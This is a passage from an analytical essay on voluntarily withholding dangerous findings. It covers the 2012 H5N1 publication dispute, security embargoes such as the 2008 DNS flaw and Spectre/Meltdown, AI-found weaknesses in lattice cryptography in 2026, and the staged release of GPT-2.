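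Health laboratories in many countries would have to know which changes in the virus to watch for, and the participants doubted that such a scattered group could keep the details confidential. If a hundred laboratories received the details and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them within a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63 per cent. Giving the details to fewer laboratories would reduce the risk but defeat much of the purpose of sharing them.

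Some participants thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the redacted details even if everyone who had them kept quiet, because neither group had used new methods. Such a scientist would still learn from a redacted paper that the experiment had worked, and this alone would reduce the risk of wasting time and money on repeating it.

Legal limits made controlled access harder still. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, wrote to a congressman in April that officials had found serious legal and procedural hurdles to setting up a system in time. According to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), his letter mentioned American export and arms-traffic rules that can restrict sending some kinds of technical information abroad. Such rules were an awkward basis for a scheme meant to get health information to other countries. Holdren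 added that the government had never needed such a system before, because the board had never recommended holding back part of a paper.

The researchers also depended on other countries for viruses. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, WHO members had adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic and receive some of the resulting benefits. Laboratories that receive the viruses must also collaborate with scientists in the countries that supplied them. On 30 December, ten days after the American announcement, the WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement.

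The framework did not strictly cover the two studies, because both groups had received their samples before the negotiations began. The WHO statement also did not condemn redaction. But if a country supplies a virus and then has to ask a foreign agency for permission to read what scientists learned from it, it has less reason to supply the next one. Amy Patterson, an NIH official, later acknowledged that leaving out details could make the United States look as if it was withholding vital health information from the regions most at risk.

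By this time several dozen people had probably seen the details. The board had 25 members, and most of the 22 people in Geneva were not on it. That estimate also includes the authors, the journals' editors and reviewers, and government staff. This was a worrying number of people to trust with a secret, although they seem to have kept the unpublished details to themselves.

### The second review

NIH asked the board to reconsider the papers after new and clarified data came up in Geneva. At a public discussion on 29 February, Fouchier said that his virus had not been highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. For months the press and the public had believed that it killed them as readily as the natural virus did. People disagree about whether Fouchier contributed to the mistake. According to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* (2012),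 the reporter who had heard him in Malta thought his account there was consistent with the one he gave on 29 February, while the virologist Vincent Racaniello thought the two conflicted.

Secrecy helped the mistake survive by keeping from the public a fact that would have weakened the case for secrecy. Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, reports that Fouchier felt unable to correct the mistake while *Science* and then the board were reviewing his paper. Fouchier said board members had misunderstood too, because his manuscript contained the information but did not make it clear enough. But he had also called the virus probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make, and he stood by that remark.

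The board met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. Its members questioned the authors, heard from flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The board set out both sides of the Fouchier vote in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012):

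| Question | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the viruses did spread and seemed as dangerous as the original strain |
| Would it help public health? | It could improve monitoring, risk assessment and preparations for a pandemic | Not soon, because natural viruses might evolve differently and health agencies could not detect a new strain fast enough |
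| What would withholding do to cooperation? | It could damage it, since other countries might think the US was hiding useful information | Cooperation was essential, but publication was unlikely to bring its full benefits in the near term |

Everyone agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive results only with those who needed them. The majority expected that researchers would very soon produce findings that nobody should distribute widely.

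The main disagreement was about how dangerous the virus was. The clarification about the ferrets could not settle this because, as Keim noted, a virus that does not kill ferrets may still be dangerous to people. The minority's doubts about monitoring are also hard to dismiss, since a list of mutations to watch for is of little use to a country that cannot test its birds quickly. But those doubts weaken the case for publishing the details more than they strengthen the case that the details were dangerous.

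Keim gave several reasons for the reversal. The board had received confidential evidence about benefits and risks, but he suspected it would still have voted against the papers in their original form. He was also influenced by a new US policy, released on 29 March, on research that others could misuse. He had always worried most about what experiment would come next, and the policy would make agencies examine proposals before work began.

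The lack of a sharing system only partly explains the reversal. The Geneva meeting had already rejected redaction partly because no such system existed, which left the board with little practical alternative to publishing the papers in full or not at all. But the majority of the board also thought the revised papers were safe enough to print, and might have recommended full publication even if a sharing system had existed.

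The board said that Fouchier should not add any information to his manuscript that would help someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result not in the manuscript. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggests that the board had this result in mind, but Osterholm would not confirm it.

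### Osterholm's complaint and the reply

In a letter to Patterson that became public on 13 April, Osterholm accused NIH officials of arranging the meeting to get the result they wanted. He directed the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but Maher reported the letter independently for *Nature* in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

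CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter, in which he wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers gave a one-sided picture of the risks and benefits. He did not allege a sinister motive, but he thought officials were more interested in getting out of a difficult position than in weighing the evidence. The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research themselves. He said nobody who monitored the virus in the field had spoken, and he called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against the Fouchier paper, said his points were valid and deserved more discussion.

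Patterson replied on 25 April, denying that NIH had designed the agenda to produce any particular decision (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). She said Osterholm had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the revised manuscripts and the new evidence, not to reconsider the originals. NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from him. A US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had spoken about monitoring and control. Other members had told her that the security briefing was thorough and helpful.

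She answered the procedural complaints better than the one about interested experts. She pointed out that the board's own members were experts chosen for their impartiality and had discussed at length whether the papers would help someone do harm, but that does not replace advice from an outside specialist with no stake in the research. The unanimous vote for Kawaoka's paper, which Osterholm supported, suggests that the meeting was not just a rubber stamp. Different speakers might have changed some votes on Fouchier's paper, though four of its twelve supporters would have had to switch sides to give the opponents a majority.

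The US health secretary and the head of NIH, Francis Collins, accepted the board's recommendation and told the journals that they agreed with full publication (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*).

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still had to deal with his own government in the Netherlands, where many officials wanted to stop publication. They had no law made for the purpose, so they turned to European rules meant to limit the spread of weapons. These rules require a licence to send certain sensitive technology or information out of the European Union, but exempt basic scientific research that has no specific practical aim.

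Fouchier claimed this exemption, though he also said his work would help with monitoring, vaccines and drugs. Van der Bruggen thought the two claims did not fit together well. The economics ministry decided the exemption did not apply and said publishing without a licence could bring up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine.

In April Fouchier told *Nature* that he would never apply for a licence to publish a scientific paper and would send the manuscript to *Science* anyway. He reasoned that the US constitution would then protect the journal's right to print it. He planned to wait until the Dutch government had discussed the research with international experts at a meeting on 23 April. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April, as PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012) reports.

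Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court. On 20 September 2013 a district court upheld it. On 15 July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because the centre had received its licence and so had nothing to appeal. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Van der Bruggen says the common view afterwards was that Dutch scientists still had to apply for a licence. It remained unclear whether they needed one to publish in a European journal, which readers anywhere could see online, or to speak at a conference.

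This part of the dispute falls outside voluntary withholding because the Dutch government threatened punishment. It was also difficult for one country to control the results. American officials could persuade two journals but had no say over the Dutch licence. If Fouchier was right about the US constitution, Dutch officials could not have stopped an American journal from printing a paper it already had.

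### Did anyone break ranks?

The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council give 2 May and 22 June as the publication dates. By then every body that had objected had withdrawn its objection:

| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February | The Geneva meeting ends, having rejected redaction for these papers |
| 30 March | The US board recommends publication |
| 19 or 20 April (sources differ) | NIH announces that it and the health secretary agree |
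| 27 April | The Dutch government grants Fouchier a licence |
| 2 May | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| 22 June | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |

In the terms used for the fission pact, this secret ended by lifting. Neither author published early, and neither journal defied the request. Fouchier came closest when he threatened to ignore the licence rule, but by then the board no longer wanted the details withheld. Carrying out the threat would have broken Dutch rules, but not an agreement with the other holders.

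Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought the board had simply accepted reality. He had opposed funding the research, so he had no stake in defending its publication. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he said much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak online. On this view the reversal was unavoidable. Fouchier had announced his success before the board saw the paper, his group disliked the request, and the editors had agreed to cooperate only under a plan that the government could not deliver.

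The Malta talk is the weakest part of this argument. Fouchier mainly revealed there that the virus could spread between mammals, which the board wanted the journals to print. The board asked them to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, and those details were still unpublished when it reversed its advice. They might well have leaked later, as Keim himself expected, but that does not explain why the board changed its mind after four months.

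The authors' resistance also had less effect than their words suggest. Fouchier's group objected to the redaction but revised its paper. Fouchier applied for the licence within days of saying he never would, and Van der Bruggen recalls that Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details in public.

The editors' conditions are better evidence for Ebright's view. If the government had insisted on redaction without offering controlled access, *Science* or *Nature* might have refused and printed everything. The government gave way before either journal had to decide, so the case can't show that such a pact would survive when someone who has the information is determined to publish it.

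The episode shows how much the success of a request to withhold results depends on who makes it and what they offer in return. An American board asked for limits on a Dutch group's results about a virus that mainly threatened people elsewhere. When a meeting that included some of the affected countries rejected redaction, the Americans would have found it hard to insist. A working system for controlled access would have answered much of the criticism, since those countries could have received the details without everyone else getting them.

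### From withholding papers to withholding money

On 29 March 2012 the US government issued a policy meant to identify dangerous research before scientists did it. Federal agencies had to check whether research on certain dangerous pathogens could be misused. If other precautions were not enough, an agency could classify the work, withdraw its funding or ask the researchers to redact their results voluntarily. The NIH official Anthony Fauci said fewer than ten existing NIH projects needed further attention. Ebright welcomed the early reviews but criticised the lack of independent oversight of the agencies doing them.

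The research pause lasted about a year. Zielinska reports in *The End of Days for H5N1 Moratorium* that it would effectively end when a new NIH policy for reviewing requests to study H5N1 came into force. Patterson had said in 2012 that the government was still trying to develop a secure way to share sensitive results, but discussions up to then had raised doubts about whether anyone could build one.

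The government later broadened the reviews and then moved towards a ban on funding. A 2024 policy covered research that could be misused and pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic. In June 2025, following a presidential order, NIH issued instructions on ending or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function research", a term for experiments that give a biological agent certain harmful new abilities. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a replacement for the 2024 policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research has benefits that do not outweigh its risks, and that nobody should do it anywhere.

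Federal agencies may no longer fund certain gain-of-function research. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the ban depends on what an experiment could produce and how much harm that could do, and is no longer limited mainly to a list of pathogens. Borderline projects can still be funded after an independent body reviews them. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised such work, says the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

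The White House is less strict about computer-based biology. Officials from several agencies will monitor advances in the use of AI in biology, but the White House has not barred funding for such work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026) that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Supporters of publication made much the same argument in 2012, but the loss is now greater. Health officials could still have learned from a redacted paper that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but would not have had that evidence if the experiment had been banned.

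If nobody does an experiment, there are no results to withhold and no authors or editors to persuade. But like a voluntary pact, a funding ban doesn't bind everyone, because some researchers don't need the money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes the government's acknowledgement in the policy that it would need further legislation to stop all such research by American organisations. Even that legislation would not stop a self-funded laboratory abroad.

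## How secrets with a deadline leak

Paul Keim hoped that redacting the H5N1 papers would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. Computer-security researchers routinely agree to embargoes for the same reason. An embargo normally works like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to whoever maintains the product.
2. The maintainers write a repair. If other products share the flaw, they bring in the other makers and agree on a date.
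3. On that date, the makers release their repairs together and credit the finder.
4. The finder publishes the technical details, either at once or after users have had time to install the repairs.

Some people who find security flaws set the disclosure deadline themselves. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes it even if no fix exists. The deadline puts pressure on makers to fix flaws they might otherwise leave for years.

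### What a date changes

Szilard and Weisskopf set no date in their 1939 telegram, so Joliot could not tell how long he would have to wait for his credit. A short, fixed wait is easier for each holder to accept and leaves less time for something to go wrong. The ten holders in the earlier example, who had a 21 per cent chance of keeping a secret for three years, would have a 96 per cent chance of keeping it for 30 days. A hundred such holders would have about a two in three chance of keeping it for 30 days.

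A deadline alone could also start a race to publish. If all the credit goes to whoever publishes first, each holder has a reason to publish the day before the deadline, and anyone who expects this has a reason to publish a day earlier. Holders can prevent the race by publishing together and naming every finder. Someone who breaks the embargo then gains a few days of attention, takes the blame for any attacks before the agreed date, and may not hear about the next flaw.

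The maker of a product and the person who finds a flaw in it can both benefit from a repair, but only if both keep the flaw secret until the repair is ready. The maker protects its customers, and the finder can claim to have made them safer. The physicists of 1939 had no repair to wait for, so they had no natural date to end their silence.

But preparing a repair means telling more people about the flaw. Once the repair is released, anyone can compare the repaired product with the original, much as Soviet readers compared the two versions of the Smyth Report.

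### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in it that could let an attacker send people to a false site. Many products shared the flaw, so no single maker could fix it. On 31 March sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a joint repair, and the makers released it on 8 July. They had kept the flaw secret for 99 days, though some were competitors.

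Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August, 29 days after the repair came out. He asked other researchers to keep a second silence until then by not speculating in public, so that network operators had time to install the repair. The makers had chosen a repair that made a whole class of attacks harder, so it did not reveal which attack had worried them.

This silence lasted 13 days. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German researcher who wrote as Halvar Flake, posted a guess about the flaw on his blog, and it was close. He respected Kaminsky's aim but doubted that silence gained anyone time, because capable attackers could work out the flaw too. Matasano Security, a company whose staff Kaminsky had briefed, then published a full explanation it had written in advance. It took the post down and apologised, but copies had already spread, and other people released working attack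 code within days. Kaminsky thought 13 days were better than none.

Dullien had not promised to keep the secret, so his post was a rediscovery. Matasano's post was a leak from inside the group, and it did more damage because it confirmed what had been a guess.

The first silence unsurprisingly held for longer than the second. Only a few people were asked to keep it, and they were repairing their own products. For the second, every security researcher in the world was asked to leave an interesting puzzle alone, though most of them had no part in the repair or the credit.

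### The processor flaws of 2018

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in computer processors that could let a program read data it should not see. Google's Project Zero reported them to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Google did not enforce its usual 90-day disclosure deadline, because the repairs involved chips, operating systems and cloud services. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but did so on 3 January, 216 days after the first report. Google said it published early because press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

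Programmers develop the Linux operating system in public, so outsiders could watch the repair being made. In late 2017 they began to speculate about why such a large change, which would slow computers down, was being hurried through. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why AMD's chips did not need the change, which gave readers a good idea of the problem. *The Register*, a British technology site, reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January.

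Several other researchers had found the same flaws independently, including a group at Graz University of Technology in Austria and the American cryptographer Paul Kocher. They reported their findings to the manufacturers and joined the embargo, and the final announcement credited them. An outsider who rediscovers a software or hardware flaw has an obvious place to report it, so the people already keeping the secret don't have to go looking for them. Szilard, by contrast, had to guess which laboratories might be counting neutrons and write to each one.

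The long secrecy was unfair to those who were not told. Intel did not tell the American government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws when they became public. Smaller cloud companies had to start their repairs when attackers could already read about the flaws.

### Anthropic's lattice results

Rumours of another secret spread in November 2026, several days before its content came out. It concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank logins private. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break widely used methods such as RSA, so the American standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expected these problems to be hard even for quantum computers.

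Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to look for weaknesses in this mathematics. It gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing the results. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that researchers in the field learned of the main finding after a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November.

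On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming and that it would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the post set off speculation about a breakthrough. Weis then said that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement. Reuters, citing three people, reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement.

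By Monday some outsiders had guessed the subject. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Mert Mumtaz, the head of a cryptocurrency company, was dismissing a possible lattice result as a "nothingburger" before anyone had published it. The review group's membership may have been a clue, since many of its members had attended the MIT workshop. NPR then published details from three reviewers who spoke anonymously. Anthropic released four papers that night, 30 November.

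One paper describes a quantum algorithm that attacks the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA and is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough. For example, a method that takes a million times *n* steps is faster than one that takes *n*² steps only when *n* is greater than a million. Anthropic said its algorithm was far slower than existing methods at the sizes people use, and that its attempts to make it a practical threat had failed. The other three papers made the company more confident in "unstructured" lattices, which lack the extra regularity that makes the two standards efficient.

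The review group agreed that there was no practical threat. It estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. But according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and thought the important question was whether improvements could ever make it practical against the real standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because far smaller quantum computers would break the older systems. Anthropic had shown drafts to several of the group's members, so they had time to study the work before it became public.

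Unlike the embargoes of 2008 and 2018, this one mainly gave experts time to check the results. Nobody needed to repair anything, so the leak gave attackers nothing useful, but the rumours still did some harm. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, said before publication that he did not think the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public.

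Anthropic might have avoided the rumours by publishing at once. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, its page on earlier work, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and says that the company published the full details with demonstration code. HAWK was still a candidate in a NIST competition, so no deployed system depended on it.

Immediate publication can cause alarm too. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, published what he believed was an efficient quantum attack on lattice problems. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024) reports that experts took eight days to find an error. They could start checking right away because they had the whole argument, whereas the people worrying about Anthropic's result in November had only hints.

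### The discoveries nobody named

On Wednesday 2 December the NSA, the American agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, issued a joint statement with two other federal bodies. They said that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They did not name the companies or the cryptography.

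That assessment leaves room for a threat that is immediate for a few targets, or one that becomes widespread later. In a separate notice on the same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It did not say that anyone had broken current encryption. Geller (2026) reported the next day, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had broken it.

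Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, issued a joint statement supporting the US call to upgrade encryption systems. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on "something" that was a big deal, and that "we can't give you all the details yet", according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The word "yet" suggests an embargo, but Prince gave no date.

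Some readers assumed that the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. A US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to the version of the Journal's article that Hindustan Times published as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. This is one unnamed official's account, but it fits the agencies' advice. NSA's recommended suite includes lattice-based methods, so telling everyone to adopt them faster would be an odd response to a serious lattice attack. The official would not say which companies had reported the weaknesses, and Anthropic may be among them.

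| | Lattice results | Undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic, using unreleased Claude models | AI companies that the agencies did not name |
| Affects | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography now in use |
| Who can check it | Anyone who reads the papers | Only people with access to the details |
| Official or expert assessment | No practical threat at present | No immediate and widespread threat |

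It is also unclear how far the silence about the second set is voluntary. The companies reported the weaknesses to a government that can classify information. If officials have ordered the companies to keep quiet, the silence is state secrecy and is little evidence of whether a voluntary embargo can hold.

### Where to look

Outsiders began guessing at the reason within hours of the warning. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve one of the two problems behind most older public-key encryption, or NSA was worried about lattices in general. The official's remark to the *Journal* counts against the second possibility. Nobody has confirmed the first, and Carter had no inside information to support it.

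The agencies' advice invites this kind of reasoning, because a reader who is told to abandon one family of methods for another will suspect the first family. The clue is fairly weak here because NSA had been recommending the same move for years. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* also points out that a rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases takes effect on 1 January 2027, which could explain some of the urgency. The new information was that AI companies had found something and that the government took it seriously.

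Even a rumour can be enough to help a rival. Suppose a company has a model that can solve exactly one of 200 open problems, but the company does not know which one. If it tries them in random order, it will need about 100 attempts on average. If a rumour narrows the list to ten, the average falls to five or six. The company can also infer from the rumour that the search is worth paying for, just as Flerov inferred from the missing fission papers that someone considered the subject important.

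AI makes this more serious because each attempt can be cheap. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems in mathematics. It estimated that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total at its prices for an earlier model, Sol. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that once people knew which problems to try, both Sol and Anthropic's Fable proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Both models already had the ability to do this, but nobody had asked them to, or at least not in the right way.

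That comparison may exaggerate how easy rediscovery is. People who tried the other models already knew which way the answer went, whereas a rival who hears a rumour about encryption usually doesn't know that. OpenAI also said that it had tried other major problems without success, so the $2,000 excludes the cost of failed attempts, which a company searching blindly would also have to pay.

### Two proofs on one day

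On 23 November 2026, a week before the lattice papers, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a problem in the theory of computation dating from 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The permanent closely resembles the determinant, which computers can calculate quickly, but the conjecture implies that no comparably efficient method using only addition and multiplication exists for the permanent.

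RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI and that the two proofs differ in approach. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had passed three independently written checking programs. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes Anthropic's warning that no human mathematician had checked its proof. The programs show that the proof establishes what the Lean files state, but people still have to confirm that those files state Valiant's conjecture correctly.

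If both proofs are right, two rival laboratories reached the same result independently and at nearly the same time, as the Columbia and Paris groups did with neutrons in 1939. The six hours do not measure how far apart the discoveries were, because OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and hurried to publish when it saw Anthropic's. It is less likely that OpenAI produced and formalised a different proof in an afternoon, though with these models one can't entirely rule that out.

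The laboratories also had a public hint that current models were making progress on Valiant's conjecture. One of OpenAI's ten results in August was a step towards it, a new lower limit on the work needed to calculate the permanent. The November proofs were therefore probably less of a coincidence than they look.

The earlier calculation of rediscovery treated outside groups as independent, each with a steady chance of success. But laboratories that have similar models and read the same papers are more likely to succeed at around the same time. A secret might be safe for years while no model can find it, then last only weeks once the best models can. The holder would get little warning, because its rivals also keep their progress private.

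One pair of proofs can't show how often rediscovery happens, because outsiders notice when two companies publish the same theorem on the same day but can't count the results that only one company has. In their statement of 2 December, the agencies wrote of discoveries by more than one company. If two companies reported the same weakness, rediscovery has already happened, but they may equally have reported different ones.

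### Naming the affected algorithms

Publication of the lattice papers let people respond because they knew which methods were affected. The next day Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, pointed to encryption methods that the attack left untouched. He also said that systems for computing on encrypted data had too few alternatives to lattices, and called for researchers to develop some as a backup. After the warning of 2 December, nobody without a briefing could do the same for the undisclosed discoveries.

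Naming the algorithms would most help organisations short of money and staff, which cannot replace everything at once and need to know what to replace first. It would also reduce the advantage of the companies that had been briefed, which can already protect their own products while others guess. Independent cryptographers could then look for errors, as they did with Chen's paper.

The argument for not naming the algorithm is that attackers can act on the name faster than defenders can. A rival laboratory or a foreign intelligence service could set its models to work on the algorithm the same day. Defenders may need years, because some devices have cryptography built into hardware that their owners cannot easily change. Naming the algorithm also might not change the advice much, if the remedy for every older public-key method is to move to the same new standards.

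Keeping the method of attack secret also protects messages that were copied before their encryption was replaced. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Replacing the encryption protects new messages, but anyone who has copied the old ones can still read them once the method is public. The danger from an ordinary software flaw largely ends when users install the repair, whereas some of this danger would remain for as long as the old messages mattered.

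The weak point of this case is the time it requires. The federal deadline for completing the move to post-quantum cryptography is 2030, so the silence would have to last at least three years to protect systems until they had changed. The processor embargo broke down just before its 222 days were up, and the silence Kaminsky requested lasted 13 days. The secret could also be stolen. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have themselves proved vulnerable to hackers, who might steal any code-breaking methods the companies hold.

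The holders could instead name the algorithms that people should replace first and withhold the method of attack. Kaminsky did much the same in 2008, when he publicly disclosed that DNS had a flaw but not how it worked. He could do so because a patch was ready the same day. With encryption, the new standards are ready but most of the installation work remains, so naming the vulnerable algorithms now would give attackers a longer head start than Dullien's guess did.

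## What ended the withholding of AI models, 2019 to 2026

The companies that reported weaknesses in encryption withheld knowledge, whereas AI developers often withhold only a model's weights, having already published a paper that describes how the model works and how well it performs. A rival who reads the paper learns that the model is possible and roughly how to build one, but still has to find the data, computing power and skill.

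### GPT-2 and its imitators

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and could sometimes continue a passage coherently for a page or more. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

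OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish it. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

In May the company switched to what MIT Technology Review describes as a ramp-up to the full model, releasing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each:

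| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8 per cent |
| May | 355 million | 23 per cent |
| August | 774 million | 50 per cent |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100 per cent |

The November date comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). By then, OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's full weights for 264 days.

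During that time OpenAI gave four outside research organisations controlled access to study the larger models, and it published a standard legal agreement so that other developers could share models in the same way. This was simpler than what the virologists of 2012 had needed, because OpenAI had only a few partners.

Other developers also withheld models. In its August review, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had decided against releasing the large version. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had made the same decision about Grover, a similar model. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and noted that this matched what others had released.

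OpenAI did not mention any agreement among the groups, so each was withholding its models because it expected the others to do the same. OpenAI found it difficult even to talk to the other groups, because the conversations concerned proprietary systems and it often didn't know whom to approach.

Connor Leahy, a student, was one of the people who tried to copy GPT-2. He used free computing time from Google, announced that he would publish his weights on 1 July, and asked anyone who thought he was wrong to persuade him. In his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complained bitterly about Google's documentation, which suggests that much of the difficulty was ordinary engineering.

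Leahy talked with three OpenAI researchers for an hour without changing his mind. He was then persuaded by Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, the organisation for which Grace had studied Szilard's campaign. Shlegeris's argument hardly depended on GPT-2. He argued that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. Six days after his first essay, Leahy announced that he would not release the weights.

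Leahy gave up little by not publishing his model. He acknowledged in *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original, and it was weaker even than the smallest version OpenAI had already released. He called his decision mostly symbolic. The episode is good evidence that a stranger can be talked out of publishing, but it does little to show that Leahy would have withheld a working model.

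A second replication ended differently, with Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues publishing the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model after OpenAI's August release. *OpenGPT-2* reports that two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had reproduced many of OpenAI's results. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it. The team's work was also made easier by adapting the code for Grover, whose developers were withholding their own largest models.

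Gokaslan and colleagues said they published because so many people could do the same that secrecy offered little protection, and because large language models were the best available tool for countering text written by similar models. They had also tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success. A reply might not have changed their plans, but it would have given OpenAI a chance to make its case, as it had with Leahy.

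The Brown release was a rediscovery. It ended OpenAI's exclusive control of a model of this kind, but the original weights stayed secret until OpenAI released them in November. The replica probably did not force that decision, since OpenAI had said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had kept to the plan, even though larger models had since come out, because it wanted to give others a complete example of a staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it thought the weights would help people detect text generated by GPT-2.

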